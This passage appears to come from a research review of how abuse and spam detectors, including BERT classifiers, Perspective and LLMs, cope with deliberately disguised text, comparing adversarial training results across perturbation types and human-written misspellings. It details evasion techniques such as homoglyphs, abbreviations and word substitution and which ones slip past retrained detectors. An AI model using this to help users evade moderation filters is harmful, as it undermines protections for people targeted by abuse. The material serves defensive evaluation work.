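Most of the successes of adversarial training described so far come from tests in which the attacker used the same perturbation types the detector was trained on. A platform can't rely on this, because users choose their disguises after the detector is deployed and, as Li and colleagues remarked in the TextBugger paper, attackers seldom publish their methods. Researchers therefore also test retrained detectors on "unseen" perturbations, but they use the word for several different things, and a detector can pass one kind of test and fail another.

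### Three meanings of "unseen"

Sometimes only the attack procedure is new. The procedure determines how an attack program picks the words to change, which changes it tries and when it stops. Two programs can pick words in different ways and still both produce "idoit". In that case, training a detector on one program's output already covers most of what the other produces.

A new perturbation type is a harder test. A detector trained on swapped letters may have learned nothing that helps with homoglyphs, because the two change the tokeniser's output in different ways.

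The text can also come from a new source, such as another platform or a later year, whether or not anyone has disguised it. The 2018 detectors that Gröndahl and colleagues tested did badly on other researchers' datasets even without an attack.

A detector that does well on messages from a new source can still fail on a new type of perturbation. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, trained BERT to recognise spam text messages. It caught 910 of 913 fraudulent messages from a separate collection published in 2024, but only 41.3% of spam from its original dataset after a program had inserted homoglyphs. The new collection was fairly easy because 93% of its messages were similar in meaning to some spam message in the original dataset, whereas the detector's training had not prepared it for letters from other alphabets.

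### Why a detector can't learn every variant

Inserting one space inside each word of a ten-word message gives about a million versions if every word has five letters. If every word has six letters, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 versions, or 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176 if the user may also leave words whole. These are all versions of one message under one type of perturbation. A million different training copies of the message with six-letter words would cover only about a tenth of the 9.8 million versions in which every word is split.

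A detector that learns individual words instead of whole messages doesn't have to be trained on every version of a message. The ten words have five split forms each, and a detector that has learned all 50 can handle any combination of them. Adversarial training can therefore work on the perturbation types it covers, despite the huge number of possible messages. But every further insult adds five more forms, and every further perturbation type adds its own. The retrained classifiers of Pruthi and colleagues failed in this way, on words that had not been misspelt in training.

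The detector can recognise the perturbed form of a word it has seen only intact in training if it has learned what the perturbation does. From "id iot" and "stu pid", it would have to learn that a space inside a word doesn't change the meaning, and apply this to "mo ron". A subword tokeniser makes this difficult because the model has to learn from other text which letters each token contains.

Even then, the detector has learned a rule about spaces, which does not help against homoglyphs. To handle a type of perturbation it was not trained on, it needs to work more like a human reader, who compares an odd string with known words by shape or sound and checks the guess against the rest of the sentence.

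A detector can also appear to generalise when it has only learned to treat strange spelling as a sign of abuse. This can happen if developers perturb only abusive messages. The detector will then flag many new kinds of disguise, because most of them look strange, but it will also flag harmless messages with typos, such as "See you tomorow". Perturbing harmless messages in the same way, in both training and testing, makes this shortcut useless.

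### Amazon's ToxicTrap study

*Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues at Amazon Web Services, 2023) reports the strongest positive result in abuse detection. It introduces ToxicTrap, an attack program that needs only a detector's outputs. The program replaces each word of an abusive message in turn with a marker for an unknown word and records how much the score for "benign" changes. Starting with the most influential word, it then tries misspellings, homoglyphs and 20 words of similar meaning until the detector labels the message benign or the program reaches its limits. A replacement must be the same part of speech, and the message must stay close to its original meaning, as measured by another language model. The stated limit on changes is 10% of the words, but the average for tweets was 19%, so this limit can't have applied there as described.

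Bespalov and colleagues used the ToxicTrap attack on three detectors. Two classified Wikipedia comments from Jigsaw, one as toxic or not and the other with several labels. The third, based on a version of BERT, sorted tweets into hateful, offensive and neither. When the detectors had no defence, ToxicTrap succeeded against 99.27% and 98.75% of the comments it attacked, and 72.23% of the tweets.

They then retrained one version of the tweet detector on messages from ToxicTrap and another on messages from five older attack programs they had adapted to toxicity detection. The scores on clean text are averages over the three classes.

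| Training of the tweet detector | ToxicTrap's success rate | F1, clean text | Recall, clean text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.23% | 0.730 | 0.710 |
| With ToxicTrap's own messages | 11.17% | 0.738 | 0.723 |
| With messages from five other attacks | 6.08% | 0.685 | 0.641 |

Surprisingly, training on five other attacks protected the detector better than training on the attack it would face. A variant of ToxicTrap that ranks words by deleting them gave the same order: its success rate fell from 71.46% to 21.97% after training on its own messages and to 8.28% after training on the five other attacks. (An appendix assigns the 11.17% to this variant instead, so it isn't certain that training and test matched exactly in that row.)

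Bespalov and colleagues suggest that an unseen attack may share "similar underlying patterns" with the attacks used in training. Comparing the changes each attack makes shows how much the attacks have in common.

| Change made by ToxicTrap | Training attacks that make it too |
|---|---|
| Inserting a letter | DeepWordBug, TextBugger |
| Deleting a letter | DeepWordBug, TextBugger |
| Swapping neighbouring letters | DeepWordBug, TextBugger |
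| Substituting a homoglyph | TextBugger |
| Replacing a word with one of similar meaning | TextBugger, A2T, TextFooler, PWWS |

The adapted TextBugger makes all five kinds of change by itself. For word replacements, the candidate words also overlap. A2T, like ToxicTrap, picks from a word's 20 nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors, and TextFooler picks from the 50 nearest in the same set. The detector had therefore probably been trained on many of the words that ToxicTrap would substitute. Only the way of ranking words and the limits on each change were new in the test. The result is good evidence that adversarial training can protect against a new attack procedure, but the test included no new types of perturbation.

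The same programs could have been used to test a new type of perturbation. TextBugger is the only training attack that uses homoglyphs, so a detector trained on the other four would not have seen them before ToxicTrap. Bespalov and colleagues mention experiments that left out one attack at a time, but they don't give the results separately. They also observe that a detector trained without TextFooler still learns about similar word replacements from the other attacks.

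The detector trained on five attacks was also trained on more perturbed messages than the others, so the comparison does not show that the variety of attacks caused the improvement. Training on more messages from ToxicTrap might have worked as well.

The test relies heavily on word replacement. When Bespalov and colleagues disabled all spelling changes, the attack still succeeded on 66.70% of tweets against the undefended detector, compared with 72.23% for the full version. The 6.08% success rate after retraining is therefore weak evidence of how well the detector would handle an attacker who only misspells words. Some replacements also removed the abuse. One training attack turned a tweet labelled abusive into "More curious lady Templars", and training on such examples under their original labels teaches the detector to flag harmless sentences.

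Adversarial training lowered recall on clean text by an average of 0.069 across three classes, a total of about 0.21. The test set contained 1,897 offensive tweets but only 145 hateful ones. If the whole loss was in the hateful class, the detector misclassified about 30 more hateful tweets than before. Bespalov and colleagues don't report recall by class, so the detector may have labelled these tweets offensive, in which case a moderator would still see them, or it may have missed them altogether.

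The success rates cover only messages that the detector flagged before the attack. The undefended detector seems to have flagged 96.6% of the abusive tweets, so it would have caught about 27% of them under attack. The paper doesn't report the share that the retrained detectors flagged before the attack, so it is unclear how much abuse they caught under attack. ToxicTrap also perturbed only abusive messages, so the retrained detectors could have learned to treat odd text as abusive. A test on perturbed harmless tweets would have shown whether they had.

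The defence was much weaker on Wikipedia comments. After training on ToxicTrap's own messages, the single-label detector still failed in 60.28% of attacks and the multi-label detector in 71.70%. Training did make the single-label detector harder to attack, as ToxicTrap needed about 104 queries per message instead of 48 and changed 13% of the words instead of 7%. Bespalov and colleagues report no Wikipedia results for training on the five other attacks, so their most encouraging figure comes from one detector and one set of tweets.

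### Nine types and the detectors already in use

*Toxicity Detection Towards Adaptability to Changing Perturbations* (Kang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces DynEscape, a benchmark that keeps perturbation types separate. It contains about 38,000 messages from a Jigsaw dataset, divided equally among nine types, with 2,584 messages of each type for training and 1,294 for testing.

Five types change characters by inserting symbols, repeating letters, swapping letters, removing letters or substituting homoglyphs. Two act on words or phrases, by masking letters (as in "i\*iot") or using abbreviations. The last two add text before the message, either random harmless words as a distractor or a claim to authority such as "I am a scientist".

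Half of the messages are toxic and half are not, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Kang and colleagues perturbed both halves in the same way to keep detectors from treating perturbation as a sign of toxicity. They also had three students compare 50 messages of each type with the originals. The students rated how well the meaning had survived on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average score was 0.88.

The first test used nine detectors without further training, and the table gives accuracy in per cent for five of them. Detoxify is an open-source detector trained on Jigsaw data, used here in its original English version. ChatGPT and Llama 3 were asked whether a text was toxic.

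| Perturbation type | Perspective | OpenAI moderation | Detoxify | ChatGPT | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average before perturbation | 87 | 84 | 89 | 83 | 85 |
| Inserted symbols | 77 | 66 | 62 | 69 | 39 |
| Repeated letters | 65 | 52 | 64 | 75 | 34 |
| Swapped letters | 70 | 61 | 62 | 61 | 38 |
| Removed letters | 61 | 56 | 58 | 60 | 39 |
| Homoglyphs | 65 | 51 | 57 | 76 | 43 |
| Masked letters | 63 | 59 | 59 | 58 | 39 |
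| Abbreviations | 51 | 51 | 56 | 45 | 31 |
| Claim to authority | 66 | 84 | 72 | 56 | 51 |
| Distractor | 64 | 81 | 76 | 50 | 50 |

Every detector in the table performed close to or below chance on abbreviations. Their other weaknesses differed. OpenAI's service was little better than chance on homoglyphs and repeated letters but handled added text well, while ChatGPT handled homoglyphs and repeated letters well but did poorly on added text. A multilingual version of Detoxify scored 83% on homoglyphs, compared with 57% for the English version.

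These figures exaggerate how badly detectors do on disguised text in general. Kang and colleagues perturbed each message up to about five times and kept it only if a detector then mislabelled it, which removed the easy cases. This filter may also explain why Llama 3 did worse than guessing. The figures also date from 2024. *ContiGuard* (Kang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lists the same values for Perspective and OpenAI, which suggests that it reuses the old results. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026), a benchmark of disguised Chinese characters, found a loss of only about 5 points of accuracy across twelve language models, but it is not directly comparable with DynEscape because the language, models and selection of messages differ.

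### Training on one type and testing on eight

Kang and colleagues then trained nine BERT detectors, each on messages with one perturbation type, and tested each detector on all nine types. In the next table, rows show the type used in training and columns show the type used in testing. The last column is the average over the eight types the detector was not trained on. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

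| Trained on | Insert | Repeat | Swap | Remove | Homoglyph | Mask | Abbreviate | Authority | Distractor | New types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert | **81** | 74 | 61 | 62 | 72 | 78 | 69 | 50 | 50 | 64 |
| Repeat | 50 | **84** | 51 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 51 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Swap | 52 | 51 | **86** | 80 | 53 | 63 | 73 | 50 | 50 | 59 |
| Remove | 80 | 60 | 81 | **85** | 72 | 80 | 72 | 50 | 50 | 68 |
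| Homoglyph | 54 | 68 | 64 | 67 | **81** | 57 | 61 | 51 | 50 | 59 |
| Mask | 74 | 76 | 73 | 71 | 74 | **84** | 71 | 50 | 50 | 67 |
| Abbreviate | 58 | 73 | 80 | 77 | 69 | 73 | **80** | 50 | 51 | 66 |
| Authority | 51 | 54 | 65 | 70 | 55 | 55 | 54 | **93** | 90 | 62 |
| Distractor | 51 | 58 | 56 | 62 | 51 | 53 | 55 | 92 | **91** | 60 |
| All nine | 85 | 84 | 86 | 87 | 82 | 85 | 84 | 93 | 91 | – |

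The nine detectors averaged 85% on the type of perturbation they were trained on and 62% on other types, which is about a third of the way from guessing to 85%. Of the 72 scores on new types, 24 were below 52%. Kang and colleagues conclude that detectors trained on one type cannot generalise to others, and the 2026 paper reports the same pattern.

The table supports a less sweeping conclusion, because protection transfers well between some types of perturbation. Training on removed letters gave 81% on swapped letters, and training on swapped letters gave 80% on removed ones. Both types leave a word made up only of letters, most of them still in place. Protection also transferred almost completely between the two types that add text in front of the message, but detectors trained on spelling changes performed at chance level on both.

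Transfer often works in only one direction. A detector trained on removed letters reached 80% accuracy on inserted symbols, but one trained on inserted symbols reached 62% on removed letters. Repeated letters were the extreme case. A detector trained on masked letters reached 76% on repeated letters, but one trained on repeated letters scored exactly 50.00% on five other perturbation types. On a balanced test set, that suggests it gave practically every message the same label.

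The failures on added text are puzzling, because a distractor leaves the insult in its normal spelling. These detectors trained only on perturbed messages, which may explain the failures. Adversarial training normally adds such messages to clean ones, so that the detector also learns from correctly spelled insults such as "idiot". But training on disguised text alone doesn't always hurt performance on clean text. When Lee and colleagues trained a multilingual model only on disguised Korean, its F1 on undisguised sentences was 96.3, slightly above the 95.1 it reached after training on undisguised sentences. DynEscape's filter may also be a cause. It kept messages whose obvious cues had misled a detector, and a new detector trained on them may learn to give those cues less weight.

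Detectors trained on one type of perturbation had mixed results on messages that combined two. The detector trained on inserted symbols fell from 81% to between 72% and 75% when a message also contained a second character-level type. The detector trained on swapped letters scored 83% on messages that also had removed letters, but 55% on messages that also had repeated letters. A user may therefore be able to evade a detector trained on one type by adding another, though not with every combination.

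A single detector trained on all nine types averaged 86%, slightly better than the nine specialists on their own types. BERT can therefore learn all nine at once, so the poor scores were due to the detectors' training data rather than BERT's capacity.

In practice, a platform's developers would train on every type of perturbation they knew about, and users would then invent another. Kang and colleagues didn't train a detector on eight types and test it on the ninth, but their results give some reason for hope. For each of the nine types, training on at least one of the other eight gave an accuracy within 8 points of training on the type itself. The largest gap was for repeated letters, where accuracy was 76% after training on masked letters and 84% after training on repeated letters. If a detector trained on eight types kept the benefit of the most useful ones, it could do far better on the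 ninth than the average of 62% suggests. However, this comparison uses the best match for each type, chosen after seeing the results, and mixing the training data might weaken some of the benefits. A new type may also not closely resemble any of the known ones.

### Few experiments withhold a whole type

Few abuse-detection experiments withhold whole perturbation types from training, and those by Kang and colleagues are the main exceptions. Papers from 2025 and 2026, including that of Lee and colleagues, more often train and test on the same types. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, "held-out" means a separate portion of the messages, not new perturbation types. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which describes a safety filter for Russian and English, trained on 38,729 disguised examples of eight types. Its robustness test applies five of those types to new messages and includes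 no new types.

*Cross-Platform Chinese Offensive Comment Detection via Dual-Threshold Hard Example Mining* (2026) similarly observes that most improvements in Chinese have come from adding large amounts of training data or preparing for specific perturbation types. These choices make sense for a developer who wants the best product, since withholding a known type would only weaken it. But the published scores then can't predict how the product will perform against a new type. They may overestimate that performance, since the RoBERTa detectors still missed zero-width characters after several rounds of retraining.

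In the clearest recent test, Salman and colleagues trained BERT to detect spam using tens of thousands of text messages, and then added perturbed copies of 10% of the spam. One version of the detector was trained on nine perturbation types. Another was trained on only two, inserted letters and invisible characters, so the other seven were new to it in the test. Each perturbation type was tested on up to 300 messages, all of them spam, so the accuracies in the table are also recall.

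| Perturbation | No adversarial training | Trained on two types | Trained on nine types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted letters (in both) | 96.9% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Invisible characters (in both) | 94.9% | 98.7% | 94.6% |
| Inserted spaces | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
| Deleted letters | 95.2% | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| Keyboard look-alikes | 96.4% | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| Replaced words | 97.2% | 99.2% | 98.9% |
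| Swapped letters | 95.9% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Homoglyphs | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% |
| Reversed display order | 86.5% | 94.2% | 98.2% |

Salman and colleagues conclude that robustness transfers almost completely within a family of perturbations but much less to changes in how the computer encodes the characters. They count the five rows from inserted spaces to swapped letters as relatives of inserted letters. On these, the detector trained on two types came within 2.3 points of the one trained on all nine, and on two of them it did slightly better. On homoglyphs it remained 19.8 points behind. (The attack that reverses the display order did not survive being sent to a phone, so it matters less in practice.)

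The evidence for transfer within the family is weaker than it appears. BERT already caught between 94% and 97% of these messages without adversarial training, so it had little room to improve. For inserted spaces, training on two types gave only half the improvement of training on nine. The test had 300 messages, so a difference of 0.3 points amounts to one message.

Homoglyphs are the more informative case, because the undefended detector missed well over half of the spam containing them. Training on the two other types closed about two thirds of the gap to full training, but this substantial gain could come from the shortcut. Salman and colleagues perturbed only spam, so an invisible character in the training set always meant that the message was spam. A detector that learned to treat unusual characters as a sign of spam would also catch many homoglyphs. Their robustness tests don't include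 perturbed legitimate messages, which would be needed to check for this. On clean messages, the false-alarm rate rose from 0.30% to 0.82% for the detector trained on nine types, and they don't report a rate for the one trained on two.

Misspelling also hides spam less effectively than abuse. The attack was not allowed to alter links, email addresses or phone numbers, so most of the other signs of spam could survive a misspelt word. In "You are an idiot", the misspelt word is the only offensive one. On DynEscape, where the presence of a perturbation did not indicate the label, training on inserted symbols gave 62% on removed letters and 61% on swapped ones, far below the near-perfect transfer that Salman and colleagues report within their family of spelling changes.

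## Do the defences work on disguises that real users write?

Like most of the researchers discussed so far, Salman and colleagues tested detectors on text that a program had perturbed. Such tests are easy to run and repeat, but real users don't follow a program's rules, so a defence may perform differently on their disguises. Two studies suggest that defences do worse on disguises written by people. Bitton and colleagues reported that Meta's normaliser helped much less when a red team wrote the disguises, and Lee and colleagues' Korean restoration models scored lower on reviews that real users had disguised.

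### How people disguise words

An attack program has to search for the word to change, whereas a person can guess which one matters.

In *Analyzing the Real Vulnerability of Hate Speech Detection Systems*, Aggarwal and Zesch (2022) asked people which words in a post they would disguise, then applied 12 kinds of disguise to those words, changing at most one word per post. On four datasets, the detectors were almost as vulnerable to these changes as to a white-box attack, and much more vulnerable than when a non-targeted dictionary determined which words to change. A user who knows nothing about the detector's parameters is therefore at little disadvantage. However, the participants only picked the words, and fixed rules generated the new spellings.

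Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Perturbations in the Wild* that people put hyphens inside words, repeat letters and swap in letters that sound alike. People also capitalise part of a word to bring out a second meaning, as in "democRATs", and combine changes, as in "demokRATs". TextBugger, by contrast, makes only one of its five changes to each word it attacks.

People also use spellings that their readers already know. Le and colleagues showed crowd workers and professional annotators pairs of disguised texts that had both fooled a BERT detector. One text in each pair used spellings taken from real comments, and the other was produced by TextBugger. The raters more often judged the text with real spellings to be closer to the original meaning and more likely to be written by a person. Some relied on spellings they had seen in Reddit or YouTube comments, or searched Reddit for the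 spelling. They thought "mor0ns" looked like something a person would write, but "ewited" for "edited" did not.

This habit helps defenders as well as attackers. If many people use the same disguise, a developer can collect examples of it and train a detector on them.

### Grouping variants by sound and spelling

Le and colleagues built a program called ANTHRO to collect such spellings. It gives each word a code for its sound and looks for variants among the words with the same code. They ran it on about 18 million texts from nine datasets, chosen for their hate speech, sensitive search queries and similar material. About 70% of the texts were hateful comments on online news.

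The code is based on Soundex, an older system for indexing surnames. Soundex keeps the first letter, drops the vowels after it and turns the remaining consonants into digits, using the same digit for similar sounds. "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. ANTHRO's version also recognises characters that look like letters, such as "1" for "i", and can keep more than one letter at the start. If it keeps two, "idiot" becomes ID300, with a 3 for the t and two zeros to fill the space. "Idiiot", "idoit" and "id1ot" have the same code, but "idiom" becomes ID500 because m and t have different digits.

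Grouping words by sound alone would put some unrelated words together, since "ideate" also becomes ID300. ANTHRO therefore limits the edit distance between a word and its variants. "Idiiot" and "id1ot" are one edit away from "idiot", while "ideate" is three, so a limit of one or two excludes "ideate". For their attacks, Le and colleagues set the limit at one edit, ignoring capitalisation. This also excludes "idoit" and "idiiiot", which are two edits away. ANTHRO cannot find "id iot" at any limit, because it compares single words.

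The program collected more than 600,000 variants, but this total overstates the number of different disguises for insults. It counts "Idiot" and "IDIOT" separately and includes variants of harmless words, such as "Hi-Larious". It also includes typing errors, which the method cannot distinguish from deliberate disguises.

### Do people use the spellings that programs generate?

Le and colleagues then checked how many of the spellings generated by attack programs occur in real comments. For online news, they generated variants of more than 3,000 offensive words and searched for them in 34 million comments. For Reddit, they used only five common offensive words and counted a variant if at least 50 different users had written it. VIPER, one of the programs in the table, replaces letters with accented ones.

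| Program | Variants found on Reddit | Variants found in news comments |
|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 126 of 244 (51.6%) | 11,000 of 152,000 (7.1%) |
| VIPER | 1 of 31 (3.2%) | 25 of 19,000 (0.13%) |
| DeepWordBug | 0 of 31 (0%) | 51 of 19,000 (0.27%) |
| ANTHRO | 266 of 323 (82.4%) | 16,000 of 29,000 (55.7%) |

ANTHRO had an advantage because all its variants came from human comments. Even so, 44% of them did not occur in the 34 million news comments, which suggests that many of the spellings people use are rare.

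Someone building a defence needs to know what share of real spellings a program can produce, whereas the percentages measure what share of the program's spellings are real. TextBugger looks better on the first measure than on the second. It generated about 11,000 spellings that people had used in news comments, compared with ANTHRO's 16,000, along with about 141,000 that did not occur there. In adversarial training, those extra spellings may add little more than computing time.

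In this comparison, VIPER and DeepWordBug relied on accents and homoglyphs, and almost none of the disguises they produced matched ones that people had written. Rule-based normalisation worked best against unusual characters, so its high scores there may overstate its value on an ordinary forum. However, the comments date from 2022 or earlier, and someone who uses software to disguise text can insert such characters easily.

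### Training on human-written variants

Le and colleagues turned ANTHRO into an attack to test detectors. It chooses which words to change in the same way as TextBugger, but replaces each with the human-written variant that lowers the detector's score most. A combined attack can also use TextBugger's changes.

They tried three defences. The first put three normalisers in front of a BERT detector to remove accents, replace homoglyphs and correct spelling, the last using NeuSpell, a neural network trained on misspellings. The second was adversarial training on equal numbers of clean and perturbed examples. The variants used to perturb them came from the 34 million news comments, which did not overlap with the attacker's collection. The third was a small neural network that takes only the sound codes of words as input. The table gives attack success rates on two of the three datasets.

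| Defence | Human variants, toxic comments | Human variants, cyberbullying | Combined attack, toxic comments | Combined attack, cyberbullying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 71% | 82% | 88% |
| Three normalisers | 65% | 60% | 85% | 84% |
| Adversarial training | 41% | 35% | 72% | 67% |
| Sound codes only | 14% | 15% | 86% | 92% |

Adversarial training cut the success rate of the human variants roughly in half on two of the datasets, and from 82% to 30% on the third, a set of hate speech. The normalisers helped much less. The variants came from a source that was new to the retrained detector but not very different from the attacker's collection, since both consisted largely of news comments. The attack procedure and the method of finding variants were the same as in training.

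The protection was weaker against the combined attack, which added TextBugger's changes, so training on human-written perturbations did not fully prepare the detector for generated ones. Most developers can generate perturbations easily but have few human-written ones. The comparison does not cover their situation, because it does not include a detector trained on generated perturbations and tested on human-written ones.

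The sound-based detector resisted human variants because most of them have the same sound code as the original word, so its input didn't change. The detector works on the same principle as the word clusters of Jones and colleagues. But TextBugger can change consonants, which alters the code. The combined attack succeeded against this detector slightly more often than against an undefended BERT. A detector that uses only sound codes also cannot distinguish "idiot" from "ideate".

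### Why the spelling corrector seemed to fail

Le and colleagues report that adding NeuSpell to the other normalisers lowered TextBugger's success rate by 14.7 percentage points on average, but ANTHRO's by only 7.5. They attribute the difference to the variety of human spellings, which correctors built around common or randomly generated errors don't cover.

The results for each model suggest that capital letters made the corrector less effective against ANTHRO. With the BERT detectors, the corrector worked about equally well on both attacks, lowering TextBugger's success by 11.7 points and ANTHRO's by 12.3. With the RoBERTa detectors, it lowered TextBugger's success by 17.7 points but ANTHRO's by only 2.7. ANTHRO was the only attack that used capitals, which RoBERTa could see but the version of BERT in this test ignored. "idIOT" could therefore fool RoBERTa but was the same as "idiot" to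 BERT.

If capitals are the main cause, converting the text to lower case would be an easy fix, although it would also remove the emphasis in "IDIOT". Le and colleagues did not test this fix, so their results are weak evidence that spelling correctors handle human misspellings worse than generated ones.

### Human spellings chosen by a program

These attacks used human spellings, but a program chose among them by repeatedly querying the detector. A test on Perspective gives an idea of how much that search contributes. Le and colleagues replaced randomly chosen words in 200 toxic comments with human-written variants. Perspective's score fell from 0.95 on clean text to 0.90 with a quarter of the words replaced and 0.82 with half replaced. When the combined attack chose the words and spellings instead, the score fell to 0.12.

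They call this score precision, but the figures are probably recall, because precision is always 1 when every comment in the sample is toxic. If so, Perspective flagged about 190 of the 200 comments in their original form, 164 after random replacement and 24 under the attack.

Real users probably fall between the two conditions, because they don't pick words at random but few have the patience to try dozens of spellings for each. The range from 0.12 to 0.82 is so wide that the test gives little idea of how much disguised abuse Perspective missed in practice. The test also used the version of Perspective running in 2022 or earlier.

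The adversarially trained BERT detector's score stayed fairly constant as more words were replaced at random. Le and colleagues report a 3% to 14% improvement over Perspective, which had outperformed BERT before retraining. This is the most direct evidence in their paper that training on human-written variants helps when nobody is searching for the detector's weak points.

### The NoisyHate benchmark

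Ye, Le and Lee (2025) published a test set of human-written perturbations in *NoisyHate*. An earlier version, *NoisyHate* (2023), describes how the benchmark works. The sentences come from Civil Comments, a public collection of comments from news sites. A BERT model picked one word in each sentence, and the researchers replaced it with a variant that someone had written online. Each perturbed sentence therefore has a clean version that differs only in that word.

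Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, checked the sentences. According to the dataset's Hugging Face page, the workers had to be in the United States and have more than 1,000 accepted tasks and an approval rate above 98%. Before rating a sentence's quality, they had to click on the perturbed word. The researchers blocked workers from later batches if they couldn't find it.

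The checks reduced the set from 2,120 items to 1,707 and then to 1,339, about 63% of the original. The remaining disguises are therefore more likely to be readable. But the checks may also have removed spellings that are familiar in one community and puzzling to everyone else, and those could be the hardest for a detector.

The 2023 paper ran both versions of the sentences through Perspective and detectors based on BERT and RoBERTa, counting a sentence as toxic if it scored at least 0.5. The versions differ only in the spelling of one word, so any change in accuracy must come from that spelling. The paper concludes that human-written perturbations are still an effective attack on these systems. Using a single threshold doesn't show how far scores fell, since a drop from 0.55 to 0.45 counts the same as one from 0.95 to 0.05.

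The researchers also tested whether several spell checkers restored the original word in the perturbed sentences. They did not rerun the detectors on the corrected sentences, so the benchmark results don't show how much more abuse a detector would catch with a spell checker. The share of restored words is a poor substitute, because a detector may recognise "idiiot" without correction, or miss a sentence even after the word is correctly restored.

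Kang and colleagues later used NoisyHate in *ContiGuard* to test a detector that they kept retraining. They describe the dataset as human-written perturbed text collected in the wild. This is true of the spellings but not of the complete sentences, because one person wrote each sentence, another invented the spelling, and a program decided where to put it. A user disguising their own message might change several words or rephrase the sentence around the insult, and NoisyHate can't represent either.

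The benchmark does avoid one source of bias, the exclusion of disguises that fail to fool a model. *CRYPTEXT* (2023), which describes a searchable database of human-written variants, counts any altered text as a perturbation, whether or not it fools a model. DynEscape left out the failed disguises, although users post those on real forums too.

### How common is disguised abuse?

The value of a defence depends on how much abuse users disguise. Suppose a detector catches 90% of plainly written abuse and 30% of disguised abuse, and that a share p of all abuse is disguised. Its overall recall is

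recall = 0.90 × (1 − p) + 0.30 × p

Now suppose a defence raises recall on disguised abuse to 70% but lowers it on plain abuse to 89%. If 30% of abuse is disguised, overall recall rises from 72% to 83.3%. If only 1% is disguised, it falls from 89.4% to 88.8%. The defence breaks even at

0.40 × p = 0.01 × (1 − p), or p ≈ 2.4%

If the loss on plain abuse were seven points instead of one, the break-even share would be about 15%. These numbers are invented, but the same calculation applies to any defence that improves detection on disguised text and worsens it on clean text. A developer who doesn't know p can't tell whether such a defence will catch more abuse or less.

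The Reddit figures show that some disguises are widely used. Le and colleagues found 266 variants of five offensive words, each written by at least 50 users. But they counted spellings rather than messages, so the figures can't be converted into a value for p. A variant could have 50 users and still be rare beside millions of comments that spell the word normally.

Counting disguised messages would require deciding which misspellings are deliberate. Someone who writes "You are an idoit" may be avoiding a filter or typing too fast. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* (2025) concludes that current systems cannot reliably infer intent from short text, particularly without enough context. A detector should flag the message either way, but the distinction matters for predicting how users will respond to a new defence, because people who make accidental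 typos will keep making the same ones.

Public collections of comments are also biased, because they usually contain only what the platform left online. If a filter blocks "idiot" but misses "id1ot", the disguised form will be overrepresented in the comments that remain. A dataset compiled by searching for known insults has the opposite bias, because the search won't find "id1ot".

Outside researchers can work around this only in part. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) audited AutoMod, the moderation tool of the streaming platform Twitch, and observed that little is known about how well such tools work. The researchers created their own streaming accounts and sent comments from existing datasets to the chat. AutoMod let through a large fraction of the hateful messages, but removed them when the researchers added slurs. A tool that relies so heavily on particular words gives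 users a reason to disguise them. But such an audit can only measure how the tool handles messages the researchers choose to send, not what Twitch's users write.

Platforms could measure deliberate disguise much better. The clearest sign of intent is a user reposting a blocked message with the insult spelt differently, and only the platform has both messages. Its staff could also sample comments before filtering and label the disguises by type. Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues sorted intentional and unintentional perturbations into ten types in *Data Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation*. Three of the four researchers worked at Facebook, so at least one large platform has had a scheme for such a count.

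Platforms do not publish counts of disguised abuse, so the share of abuse that users disguise is unknown, as are the perturbation types they use most, how often a disguised message gets through, and how quickly users change tactics after a filter catches them.

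## Do the defences help when the spelling is left intact?

The insult "You are not the brightest bulb in the box" uses standard characters, spacing and spelling, so input normalisation has nothing to restore. A context-aware corrector can replace a correctly spelt word that the writer didn't mean, but here the writer meant every word. A program would have to recognise the insult before it could change the sentence to "You are an idiot", and recognising insults is the detector's job. Any protection has to come from how developers train the detector or how it combines the evidence in a message.

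### Substituted words

Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2022), in *On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers*, measured how many offensive tweets detectors miss after a program replaces words in them. They tested the two BERT detectors that came first and second in OffensEval 2019, an ensemble of three older neural networks, Perspective, and a filter that flags any tweet containing a listed word. The attacker had no access to the detector under test.

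The table shows the share of offensive tweets that each detector flagged, averaged over several runs of one version of the attack. OLID is the competition's test set, with 240 offensive tweets, and SOLID is a larger successor with 3,002.

| Detector | OLID, before | OLID, after | SOLID, before | SOLID, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, first place | 61% | 35% | 96% | 52% |
| BERT, second place | 69% | 32% | 93% | 39% |
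| Ensemble | 66% | 37% | 99% | 56% |
| Perspective | 68% | 41% | 97% | 54% |
| Word list | 54% | 38% | 82% | 41% |

In individual runs, the four trained detectors lost between 11 and 46 percentage points on OLID and between 33 and 69 on SOLID. The losses on SOLID were larger mainly because the detectors started higher. On average, the detectors lost a similar share of what they had caught before, 40% to 54% on OLID and 43% to 58% on SOLID. The second-placed BERT detector lost the most on both. Rusert and colleagues think this is because it deletes very common words before classifying a tweet, which leaves it with less context when an offensive word is gone.

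They tested no defence against these substitutions. They suggested periodically retraining detectors on posts that users or moderators had caught but automatic detection had missed. The ToxicTrap study gives some reason to expect this to help. In it, Bespalov and colleagues reduced ToxicTrap's success rate by training on other programs' substitutions, although many of the replacement words probably overlapped.

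*Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest* (Rusert and Srinivasan, 2022) tests a defence against substitution, but on film reviews, business reviews and news. The method draws 100 random samples from a text, each containing 30% of its words or sentences, classifies every sample and takes a majority vote. Attack programs usually change only about a tenth of the words, so the samples still contain plenty of the original evidence. The defence reduced attack success rates from mostly 90–100% to 13–36%, and accuracy on clean text stayed within seven points of the original. When the attack program could test its changes against the defence, its success rate fell further, usually to below 10%. Rusert and Srinivasan attribute this partly to the random sampling, which made the program's feedback unreliable, so the lower rate may reflect bad feedback as much as a strong defence.

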